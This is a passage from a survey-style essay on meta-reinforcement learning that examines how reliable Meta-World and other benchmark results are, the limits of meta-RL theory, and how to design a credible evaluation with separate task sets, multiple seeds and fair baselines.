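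An agent that matches the Bayes-optimal policy exactly can still fail when the tasks change. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities, whereas people often become more cautious when they know they lack knowledge. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to this lack of knowledge, and tests the changes on simple decision problems.

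In the half-circle example, the Bayes-optimal policy can break down if the goal is on the other half of the circle. After searching the whole training arc, an optimal agent has ruled out every goal to which its prior gave any probability, so Bayes' rule no longer defines a belief. A trained network still produces an action, but no amount of training or testing on the original half circle determines whether it will search the other half.

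## How reliable the published benchmark numbers are

Claims that one meta-RL method generalises better than another usually rest on benchmark scores, and researchers often copy the older method's score from an earlier paper. These comparisons can mislead in three ways. The scores may differ only by chance, because two training runs of the same method rarely produce the same result. The scores may come from different set-ups, so that the methods did not solve the same problem. Or the benchmark may be too narrow to support the conclusion, even if the scores are accurate. Repeating the training with more random seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices, helps only with the first problem. All three problems affect Meta-World, a widely used benchmark for meta-RL.

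### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced the Meta-World benchmark because they thought earlier tests were too narrow to show whether an agent could learn new skills. They built 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, such as opening a drawer, turning a dial or pushing a mug under a coffee machine. The positions of objects and goals vary within each task, and each arrangement is strictly a separate MDP, so the 50 "tasks" are families of tasks.

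The main tests for meta-RL are ML10 and ML45. An agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks, then must adapt to five new ones, working out from experience which task it faces. Its score is its average success rate on those five tasks, where success typically means bringing an object within a few centimetres of its goal. A simpler test, ML1, uses a single task and varies only the positions. The agent trains on 50 arrangements and is tested on 10 new ones.

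Yu and colleagues reported these success rates:

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

On ML10, MAML succeeded on the held-out tasks more than three times as often as RL², although RL² had learned the training tasks much better. A reader could easily conclude that adapting by gradient steps generalises to new skills better than adapting through memory.

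### Two sets of rewards under one name

Later work undermines that conclusion. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's reward functions changed without documentation. The original designers had written one reward function for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. For that first task, the old reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success. The new rewards stay between 0 and 10 for every task. Papers using either version reported their results simply as Meta-World scores.

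McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² under both sets of rewards, with 10 seeds each. Each agent had 10 episodes to adapt to a held-out task before being tested on it. They compared the methods by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The results for MAML under either set of rewards and RL² under the new rewards were statistically indistinguishable on both ML10 and ML45. RL² did much worse under the old rewards, at about the level Yu and colleagues had reported.

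RL² takes each reward as an input to its network, and McLean and colleagues think that the large, unscaled values made the network hard to train. In MAML, rewards affect only the policy gradient, where a baseline fitted to each batch keeps the numbers in a reasonable range. Training RL² on the old rewards with rescaled inputs would test this explanation. If it is right, MAML's 26-point lead on ML10 in 2019 came more from the scale of the rewards than from the difference between adapting by gradients and adapting by memory. Extra seeds would not have revealed this, because they would all have used the same rewards.

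The re-run does not show that the two methods are equally good, because all the success rates were modest and a test with 10 seeds on five held-out tasks could easily miss a moderate difference.

### The effect on multi-task rankings

The change in rewards also distorted comparisons in multi-task learning. Meta-World's MT10 and MT50 tests train one agent on 10 or 50 tasks and test it on the same tasks. Its input includes the task's identity and the goal's position. The methods in the table below are therefore not meta-learners, and their scores are not evidence of how well an agent adapts to new tasks, but the scores do show how much an unreported change in a benchmark can alter a ranking.

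| Method | MT10 published | MT10 new rewards | MT10 old rewards | MT50 published | MT50 new rewards | MT50 old rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 73.6 | 26.2 | 57.3 | 58.4 | 18.6 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 84.9 | 71.4 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 60.6 |

The 2024 paper that introduced MOORE is the source of the published figures McLean and colleagues used, which put MOORE about 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization on MT10. But Soft Modularization's score was measured with the old rewards and MOORE's with the new. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the same rewards, Soft Modularization led by 1.7 points with the new rewards and by 10 with the old.

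PaCo is even more sensitive. Its published score on MT10 was 85.4%, but in the re-run it scored 73.6% under the new rewards and 26.2% under the old. Someone who ran it with the old rewards by mistake would think the method hardly worked. *Meta-World+* was written to clear up inconsistent numbers, but its own tables disagree. Another table gives PaCo's published score as 71.6%, which the re-run roughly matches, so it is uncertain how far PaCo fell short under the new rewards. That table also gives MOORE 72.0% on MT50 under the new rewards, instead of 65.3%.

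McLean and colleagues obtained 70.5% on MT10 with a fourth method, PCGrad, compared with a published 90%. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available, in which case nobody can check the published figure.

### Observations, code and scoring rules

Set-ups also differ in what the agent can observe, not only in rewards. McLean and colleagues say that in meta-RL the benchmark sets the goal's coordinates to zero, so the agent has to find the goal. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45 for an agent whose memory keeps training while it acts. In both tests, their agents could see the goal's coordinates, so they had to work out which skill the task required but did not have to search for the goal. These success rates are therefore not comparable with those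 of agents that had to search. Najar and colleagues avoid this problem within their own paper by comparing all methods under the same protocol. However, they ran the older methods with the default settings from each method's code, which may not suit Meta-World.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its experiments on a faster, hardware-accelerated variant of Meta-World. On ML45, training starts from stored demonstrations, which come from checkpoints of an earlier meta-RL run that took several days. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable with those of agents trained from scratch.

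Implementations of the same algorithm can differ enough to give very different results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three public implementations of TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with the same network and settings. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. Meta-RL has the same problem because its outer loop is usually an ordinary algorithm of this kind. McLean and colleagues, for example, used TRPO for MAML and a related algorithm, PPO, for RL².

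Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the problem persists. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, they tested five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three beat the human reference score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The three stronger implementations still differed significantly from one another in nine games. Small choices in the code often caused the differences. In a pilot study of another algorithm, DQN, one library began to reduce random exploration immediately, while another waited until much later in training.

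These differences can change conclusions. When Hundal and colleagues repeated a published study with a different implementation of one algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also found 23 papers that treat implementations as interchangeable. The small effects reported in those papers are doubtful, though a large effect could survive a change of code.

Published results also depend on how each run is scored. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined a comparison between two Atari algorithms, CURL and the older DER. CURL's reported scores were the highest evaluation results during training, while DER's were the results at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it far outscored CURL's published result, and they concluded that DER was probably the better algorithm.

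Taking the maximum score across evaluations inflates the result because it picks out lucky evaluations. Suppose an agent's true performance is the same at ten checkpoints, and each evaluation has independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value on average. Averaging these maxima over more seeds would give a more precise estimate of the inflated figure.

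### Comparing landmark methods from their papers

Hoppmann and Scholz, who trace the development of meta-RL from MAML to AdA, conclude that published results do not allow a proper comparison of the main methods. The papers use different measures. "Performance" commonly means the total reward in the test episodes, and readers have to judge the speed of adaptation from the slope of a curve. The benchmarks also became harder as the methods improved. Researchers tested early methods mainly on grid worlds and simple simulated robots, and later ones on environments such as Meta-World and XLand.

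Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a test in which simulated robots had to adapt to out-of-distribution tasks, such as running at unfamiliar speeds. RL² did surprisingly well. They think this is probably because it adapts quickly and needs little data, but they say the published results are not enough to establish the reason. Even reading off the scores is difficult. They put MAML's reward at about −500 in one place and at no better than −400 in another, when discussing the same figure. They see further empirical studies as the only remedy. The re-run by McLean and colleagues is one such study, though it covers only two meta-RL methods.

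### How many runs a comparison needs

Even when the set-ups match, a difference between results may be no larger than the variation between runs. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

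Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in about six of these the groups would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The example therefore shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. It was still a serious warning. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also found that some papers averaged only their best runs. Running more seeds makes that problem worse, because the best five of 50 runs will usually look better than the best five of ten.

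A standard formula gives the number of seeds that a comparison needs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the true difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. A difference of 5 points then requires 16 seeds per method, a difference of 3 points requires 44, and a difference of 2 points requires 99. Other training problems have a different $\sigma$, but halving the difference always quadruples the number of seeds.

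Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference a given study had an 80% chance of detecting. With 10 seeds per method, as in the re-run of Meta-World, it is about 1.25 standard deviations, and with five seeds it is about 1.8. Both figures are slightly too low, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. The shaded bands in the plots of Najar and colleagues show one standard error on either side of a five-seed average. If the results are normally distributed, such a band has only about a 63% chance of containing the true average, and a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide.

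To measure the effect of small samples, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and compared the median score across games. Some published medians were far above or below what the same algorithm would score on average. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The median from a few runs was also biased. For one algorithm, the expected medians from five runs and from 100 differed by about a third of its average advantage over a competitor.

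Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined results on other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat, and the researchers judged many of the reported gains spurious. On Procgen, many of the claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely. This percentage is the chance that one run of the new method beats one run of the old on a randomly chosen game, not the chance that the new method is better on average. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a real improvement of about a third of a standard deviation gives only 60%. Some of the Procgen improvements may therefore be real but small.

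*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a similar check with 20 seeds on eight tasks. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods reliably. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With 10 seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still about 30% on the hardest, so the number of seeds needed depends on the task.

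Many studies stop after a few runs because the runs take so much computing time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games under the standard protocol take over 1,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 days.

### Scores that are accurate but too narrow

Precise, comparable benchmark scores do not necessarily show that an agent can learn new skills. In a common test before Meta-World, a simulated robot had to run at a new speed or in a new direction. Yu and colleagues objected that such tasks differ in only one or two numbers, so the test cannot show whether an agent could learn a different kind of behaviour. Agents may also have little left to adapt to after the first episode. In results that Hoppmann and Scholz cite for HalfCheetah with varying target speeds, several memory-based methods already did well in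 that episode.

ML1 is similarly narrow, because only the positions change. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a result in which MAML succeeded almost 100% of the time on a Meta-World task, apparently from ML1, whereas Yu and colleagues measured its success rate at 36% on the held-out tasks of ML10. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports near-perfect results on six ML1 tasks. These are good results for finding a new goal position with a familiar skill, but weak evidence for learning an unfamiliar skill. McLean and colleagues would like future benchmarks to fill the gap between the two, with more kinds of tasks and perhaps different robot bodies.

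ML10 and ML45 test unfamiliar skills, but on only five tasks, and a single task can change the average by 20 points. Suppose the five were random draws from a larger set. With $N$ held-out tasks and $S$ seeds, the variance of the average score would be

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{both}}^2}{NS},$$

where the first two terms come from differences between tasks and between seeds, and the last from seeds that suit some tasks better than others. More seeds shrink only the last two terms. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, five tasks leave a standard error of 18 points even with unlimited seeds. If seeds vary by 5 points, 10 of them contribute only 1.6.

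However, Yu and colleagues did not draw the five held-out tasks at random. They chose training tasks that resemble the held-out ones because they wanted transfer to be possible. Some of the held-out tasks may also be easier than the training tasks. In 2019 MAML did better on the held-out tasks in both ML10 and ML45, so its generalisation gap was negative. Easier test tasks are a more likely explanation for this than unusually good generalisation.

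The choice of test tasks also makes it hard to tell whether more training tasks help. PEARL improved from 0% on ML10 to 30% on ML45, and Yu and colleagues suggested that the additional training tasks had helped. When McLean and colleagues trained MAML on 10, 25 and 45 tasks, its success rate stayed about the same. Either result could depend on which tasks were tested, since five held-out tasks leave a margin of error of 0.61 even when drawn at random.

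## Why researchers rely on experiments

There are few theorems about meta-RL. In their survey, published as a journal tutorial in 2025, Beck and colleagues cite more than 370 works. Their table of theory papers has 16 entries, and only five are specifically about meta-RL: the analyses by Simchowitz, Chen, Rimon, Tamar, Ye and their co-authors. The other 11 concern supervised meta-learning or learning shared representations for several tasks. Outside the table, the survey cites three more theory papers, all on MAML-like methods, two of which study errors in gradient estimates. Beck and colleagues call research on the theory of meta-RL "limited".

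At least a dozen analyses have appeared since, including several on transformers that learn in context. Three of the new analyses extend the theory in different directions:

- *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) bounds the cost of having to learn a prior. Its agent starts with an uninformative prior, estimates a better one from the early tasks and deliberately widens it to allow for error. The reference is an oracle that runs the same kind of Thompson sampling with the true prior, so a low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as that oracle.
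- *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers transformers that learn in context while the environment changes over time.
- *MAMBA* (2024) derives bounds for tasks that split into sub-tasks. The density-estimation bound treats such a task as a single vector. With five sub-tasks of one parameter each, halving that bound takes at least 128 times as many training tasks, compared with 8 times for one sub-task.

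This is still a small literature. In the April 2026 revision of his paper, Liu cites only three earlier analyses of how meta-RL generalises.

Experiments may dominate because the theorems cover learners that are too simple, depend on assumptions that nobody can check, or give bounds too loose to be useful. Experiments may also take less effort than proofs, or do more to get a paper published.

### Theorems about simpler learners

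*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes what it takes to prove a theorem about an existing method. Opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how other agents learn. In Model-free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the agent plays a meta-game in which each step consists of complete episodes of an ordinary game. The state of the meta-game is the set of all players' current policies, and the agent's action is the policy it will use next. After each step, the opponent updates its policy.

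M-FOS had shown promising results in social-dilemma games, but it had no theoretical guarantee. Fung and colleagues give two reasons why one is hard to prove. There is very little theory on how much data meta-RL needs, even with a single agent, and the meta-game has infinitely many states and actions because policies vary continuously.

They therefore analyse a simpler algorithm, R-FOS, which rounds every policy to a point on a grid. It replaces the deep learning algorithm PPO with R-MAX, which keeps a table of all states and actions and treats rarely tried entries as if they earned the maximum reward. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions in the meta-game change gradually with the policies, which limits the error from rounding. If the inner game has $n$ players, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a grid with spacing $\lambda$ has at most

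$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{\lambda}+1\right)^{n|S||A|}$$

meta-states.

Even tiny games produce huge tables. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails once, so there is one state and two actions. With a spacing of 0.1, the table has up to $41^4$ (about 2.8 million) meta-states and about 860 meta-actions, or about 2.4 billion entries. Fung and colleagues could not fit this table in memory, so they tested a reduced version in which the agent sees only the last $h$ actions and chooses heads or tails directly. The theorem predicts that each increase of one in $h$ multiplies the data required by 16. They report that their results for $h=2$, 3 and 4, with three seeds each, agree with this prediction.

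This supports the predicted growth rate for R-FOS, but R-FOS could not run on any of the more complex games in the original M-FOS study. The theorem also does not cover two M-FOS agents trying to shape each other, the case that led to reciprocity.

Theorems about transformers involve similar simplifications, such as linear attention or a single layer. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a non-continuous transformer, mainly to simplify the proof. Simplifying a problem is a normal way to begin, but experiments are then needed to test whether the result carries over to the full method.

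### Assumptions that are hard to check

Rimon and colleagues' bound depends on the dimension of the task distribution and on how smooth its density is. Neither has a clear meaning for Meta-World, whose designers chose 50 tasks by hand. Positions on the table have coordinates, but there is no obvious way to measure the difference between opening a drawer and turning a dial.

Even when tasks have coordinates, a sample cannot establish that the density is smooth. It could have a narrow spike between two training tasks that a sample of 40 would probably miss. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out that many bounds depend on the number of states, but even this is unknown for many benchmark environments. They had to write a program that enumerated every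 state, and some environments had tens of millions.

The assumptions behind theoretical guarantees are easier to check when a program generates the tasks, because its designer knows the distribution and can sample independently by running the program again. But the program can also generate new tasks easily, which makes a theorem about a limited supply of tasks less useful. Rimon and colleagues observe that most meta-RL studies have effectively assumed an unlimited supply, drawing new tasks throughout training. Real-world tasks, such as treating individual patients or working in customers' kitchens, are more likely to be scarce, but their distribution is usually unknown.

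| Work | What the theorem assumes | Ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | Finite states, actions and costs; histories about equally likely in every task; exact optimum of the regularised objective | Images or continuous states; histories possible in only some tasks; approximate optimum |
| Rimon and colleagues | Independent tasks; known task vectors in a bounded space; smooth density; exact optimum for the estimated density | Often hand-picked tasks; learned task vectors or none; approximate optimum |
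| Liu | Independent tasks; finite states and actions; for a useful bound, a small divergence between training and test tasks | Continuous states; unknown divergence |
| Mutti and Tamar | A finite set of fully known tasks that differ noticeably | Tasks that vary continuously, known only through training |
| Fallah and colleagues | Smooth policy; bounded rewards; very small steps | Larger steps; approximate gradients |
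| Liang and Lai | One layer of linear attention; a teacher's updates as targets; weights that start near a solution | Deep softmax transformers; rewards or recorded actions as targets; random initial weights |
| Fung and colleagues | Policies on a grid; smooth meta-game; opponent that learns from a table | Neural-network policies trained with PPO |

When an assumption fails in practice, the bound no longer applies, but the agent does not necessarily perform worse. Tamar and colleagues concede that computing their exact optimum is intractable even for medium-sized problems. They add that an approximate solution might generalise just as well, because approximate training by stochastic gradient descent is known to help generalisation in supervised learning.

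### Bounds that cannot rank methods

Most users want to know which method to choose. Proving that method A is better than method B requires an upper bound on A's regret that is below a lower bound on B's, but sample-size theorems usually provide only upper bounds. If A's regret is at most 60 and B's is at most 90, A's actual regret could still be 50 and B's 10.

The sample-size theorems also cannot distinguish between the leading methods. They assume an exact optimum, so RL² and VariBAD would have the same guarantee if both reached it. In experiments, the two methods perform differently because of how they explore, what their memory retains and how well their training works, none of which the theorems account for.

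Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well bounds predict results in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen and the grid worlds of MiniGrid. They calculated several bounds on the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy in each environment, then trained PPO and DQN for up to five million steps.

For PPO, the worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of 72 billion, and its rank correlation with the actual number of steps was only 0.24. A bound for algorithms that explore systematically was typically wrong by a factor of only 20, but its correlation was just 0.26. Another bound, based on how far ahead an agent must plan, had a correlation of 0.69 but was typically wrong by a factor of 110,000. Of these three bounds, the one closest to the actual number of steps was therefore not the best at ranking problems.

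The worst-case bound also did little to help predict whether PPO would succeed at all. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. Predictions based on the bound were right 63% of the time, even with the best possible threshold.

A similar test for meta-RL would have to enumerate whole distributions of tasks. The bounds for meta-RL are probably no better, since 40 training goals were enough on the half circle, while the density-estimation bound requires millions.

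### Cost and publication

Experiments need no new mathematics for each new method, but some require a lot of computation. A typical few-shot agent adapts within tens of episodes, while methods that learn a general-purpose algorithm may need tens of thousands of episodes or more for each task. Beck and colleagues believe that these methods are studied less in large part because many academic groups lack the computing resources. Researchers seem to have responded by running smaller experiments rather than by proving theorems.

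Some indirect evidence suggests that benchmark gains matter for publication. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SimBelief and proves two theorems. One shows that the values of two tasks under the same policy differ by no more than a distance between the tasks' learned representations. The other bounds how well a policy transfers from one task to another. Neither theorem shows that SimBelief adapts better than its competitors. The paper relies on performance curves from three random seeds for that claim.

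The example suggests that theorems alone were not enough to make the case for a new method. Reviewers may prefer benchmark gains to theorems, but this is conjecture without data on which submissions they accept. Benchmarks may also dominate because they are the only available way to compare methods.

Informal definitions may be another reason researchers rely on experiments. Hoppmann and Scholz find that meta-RL lacks a compact mathematical treatment that connects theory to practical implementations. Researchers can plot a learning curve without defining exactly what it measures, but they must define a quantity precisely before they can prove a theorem about it.

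The difficulty of writing proofs is probably the weakest explanation for why researchers rely on experiments. If proofs were easier, researchers would produce more theorems, but those theorems still wouldn't show whether RL² or VariBAD performs better unless they covered how deep networks train and explore in practice.

### What theorems and experiments can justify

If a theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion is true even in cases nobody has tested. A theorem can also show that something is impossible. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if all tasks share one linear decoder, a transformer needs a compressed context of at least a certain size to reproduce a given number of TD updates exactly. That minimum is the Krylov dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that the repeated updates generate. No amount of training can make a smaller context exact. Experiments alone could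 not establish this, because even if a hundred small contexts failed, the next one might succeed.

The condition "exactly" matters because an engineer who accepted a small error could save most of the memory. On one sampled task, Zhao and colleagues found that a context accurate to 0.01 took up 88.7% less space than the statistics TD itself needs.

An experiment supports a claim about the particular tasks, code and amount of training that the experimenters tested. Extending that claim to new tasks from the same distribution requires a theorem. The margin of 0.04 for 1,000 held-out tasks, for example, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent tasks and bounded scores. Testers who can sample from the distribution can satisfy both assumptions without knowing its dimension or whether training found the optimum. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement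 Learning* (2026) also combines theory and experiment by computing certificates for any trained policy from its recorded performance.

### Whether experiments are enough

Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue that missing guarantees hold back the use of meta-RL in areas such as healthcare, finance and autonomous systems, because nobody can predict how an agent will behave in untested situations. The concern is reasonable, since a hospital cannot let an agent learn from a series of serious mistakes. But they give no example of an organisation that rejected an agent for this reason, and their own theorems would not reassure one. Their generalisation bound is

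$$\epsilon_{\text{gen}}\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal T)\ln N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks and $C(\mathcal T)$ is the complexity of the task distribution. They never define how to calculate $C(\mathcal T)$, so the bound cannot produce a number. Where the derivation should be, the paper has an instruction to "provide a step-by-step derivation of the generalization bounds". Its figures concern unrelated subjects, including how various features correlate with income.

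The bound also doesn't limit how much worse an agent performs on new tasks, because Wang, Sui and colleagues define $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ as the average reward on new tasks minus the average reward on training tasks. An agent that scores 0.9 in training and 0.1 on new tasks has an $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ of −0.8, which satisfies any positive upper limit. They only outline a proof of convergence, and they admit that assumptions such as convexity may fail in practice.

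A sound version of this theorem would bound only the average loss on tasks from the training distribution, and a held-out test has the same limitation. A hospital also has to worry about rare disasters and patients unlike those in training, so it has reason to be cautious about both the theorem and the test.

Mutti and Tamar want guarantees for a different reason. They see little incentive for resource-intensive meta-training without a guarantee that it makes learning the test task more efficient. This seems too strict, because agents on the half circle demonstrably learn to search the arc, and someone who needs an agent with that skill has a good reason to train it. A worst-case theorem about other sets of tasks does not remove this benefit. But an experiment on the half circle gives no reason to expect a similar benefit elsewhere, and a theorem could help identify the task distributions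 where meta-training is worthwhile.

Experiments can also establish general patterns without a theory to explain them. Training on more tasks improved generalisation both in video games and in DeepMind's much larger simulated world, although the networks and training methods differed. Agreement between such different studies is better evidence than a single benchmark score. Later experiments can also correct earlier ones. The re-run of Meta-World revealed the effect of the changed rewards, but only in 2025, six years after the original results.

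Theory is most useful in practice when it predicts results or suggests a better design. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, started from the observation that in about two thirds of the BRIDGE environments, an agent can act optimally by choosing, at every step, the action that would earn the most reward if all later actions were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it did not.

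They turned the observation into an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions and follows each with $m$ random continuations. With $A$ actions and an episode of $T$ steps, it needs

$$T^2A^km=T^2A^H,\qquad H=k+\log_A m$$

steps in total. The smallest $H$ that makes the algorithm reliable is the effective horizon. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, $H$ is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with about $10^{25}$ for the worst-case bound. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the new bound is still more than 100 times too high, but it is far more informative.

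Across BRIDGE, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's results and correctly predicted in 86% of cases whether PPO would succeed. It was less accurate at predicting how much faster learning would become after changes to the reward function, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

In meta-RL, the closest example is the work of Rimon and colleagues, whose density-estimation theorem led them to train VariBAD on imagined tasks, with modest gains. The effective horizon would be hard to apply to meta-RL because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment, and it does not account for generalisation between states. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic environments partly to avoid the problem of generalisation, since an agent there can succeed by learning a fixed sequence of actions. On the half circle, a fixed sequence could search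 the arc but could not stop at a goal whose position changes from task to task.

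## What a credible performance analysis contains

An applied paper on meta-RL usually has to show that its agent does well on new tasks and that meta-training is the reason. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running RL experiments, separates scientific studies from demonstrations. A single run can be enough to demonstrate that something is possible, but evidence that a method works reliably, or better than another, has to rule out luck, uneven tuning and a convenient choice of tasks.

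A hypothetical robot arm pushes a box across a table and tries to stop it on a mark. The arm cannot observe the box's mass or its friction with the table, so it has to learn them from its own pushes. Each task is one box, with a mass drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 3 kilograms and a friction coefficient drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.6. A trial is ten pushes of the same box, which starts from the same point each time. The score is the share of pushes that leave the box within two centimetres of the mark. The developers train a recurrent controller on 300 simulated boxes and want to use it on a real arm.

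### A stated claim and separate tasks to test it

The paper should name the task distribution, the number of training tasks, the length of a trial and the score. A score of 0.9 would be much less impressive if the first three pushes did not count. Writing the claim down in advance also prevents researchers from running many tests and then picking the measure on which the new algorithm looks best, a practice Patterson and colleagues warn against.

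The developers then need three separate sets of boxes. The controller learns on the training boxes. The developers use the validation boxes to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they use the test boxes once, at the end. Hoppmann and Scholz define the split this way, with whole tasks set aside. Some studies have no test set. For example, *Vintix* (2025), which presents an in-context agent, divides 102 tasks into training and validation only. If validation scores influence any design choice, they overestimate performance on new tasks.

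A simulator can supply any number of test boxes, but real tasks may be scarce. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), which is about choosing settings for machine-learning programs, has only about 50 tasks and uses five-fold cross-validation. In each of five rounds, a new learner trains on about 40 tasks and is tested on the other 10, so every task serves as a test task once. After each test task, the learner returns to its meta-trained state, so it carries nothing over to the next. Cross-validation uses scarce tasks well, but it scores five different learners, so the result describes the training procedure and not one finished agent.

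The test tasks also have to be independent, because many tasks can be made from little data. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines image classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, which researchers commonly test on 600 tasks drawn from one collection of images. In a collection of 840 photographs of textures, each task uses 100 images, so the average image appears in about 71 tasks. The usual 95% interval for one method was ±0.52 percentage points. When each image was used at most once, only eight tasks were possible and the interval was ±4.50 points. The narrow interval applies to other tasks made from the same photographs, but a user wants to know how the method would do on new photographs. The robot's developers would have the same problem if they generated 1,000 test tasks from eight scanned box shapes.

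Recent agents are often tested on very few tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) holds out 11 tasks in one of its domains, but only four in another and three in a third. The assumption-free margin for 1,000 random tasks is 0.04, so the robot's developers have no reason to stop at a handful in simulation. Trials on the real arm take time, so there they should prefer testing new boxes to repeating trials on the same ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) splits the variance of real-robot scores into differences between task configurations and noise between trials, and repetition reduces only the noise. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and there is time for 100 trials, testing 100 boxes once each gives a standard error of 0.014, while testing ten boxes ten times each gives 0.033.

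### Several training runs

A trained controller also depends on random choices during training, and a few runs can miss important failures. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on a small navigation problem did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, since $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, and the average of such a sample will be too high and seem too certain. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs. *CRAX* reports a similar effect on two of its tasks, where the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first runs happened to agree. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when results are very skewed.

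A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has measured the average run, and its width shrinks towards zero with more runs. A company that plans to train one controller and sell it needs a tolerance interval, which shows the range that contains, say, 90% of runs and settles at a fixed width. A simple substitute is to report the worst run. If runs are independent, the next one has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being worse than all $n$ so far, which is about 5% for 20 runs.

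### Baselines with equal effort

The comparison should include methods that could explain the result without meta-learning. For the robot, these are:

- the same network without a memory, trained on the same boxes,
- an ordinary policy trained on all the boxes and then fine-tuned on each test box, since Mandi and colleagues found that fine-tuning often matched meta-learning or did better,
- ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch on each test box,
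- random pushes, and a controller that receives the true mass and friction.

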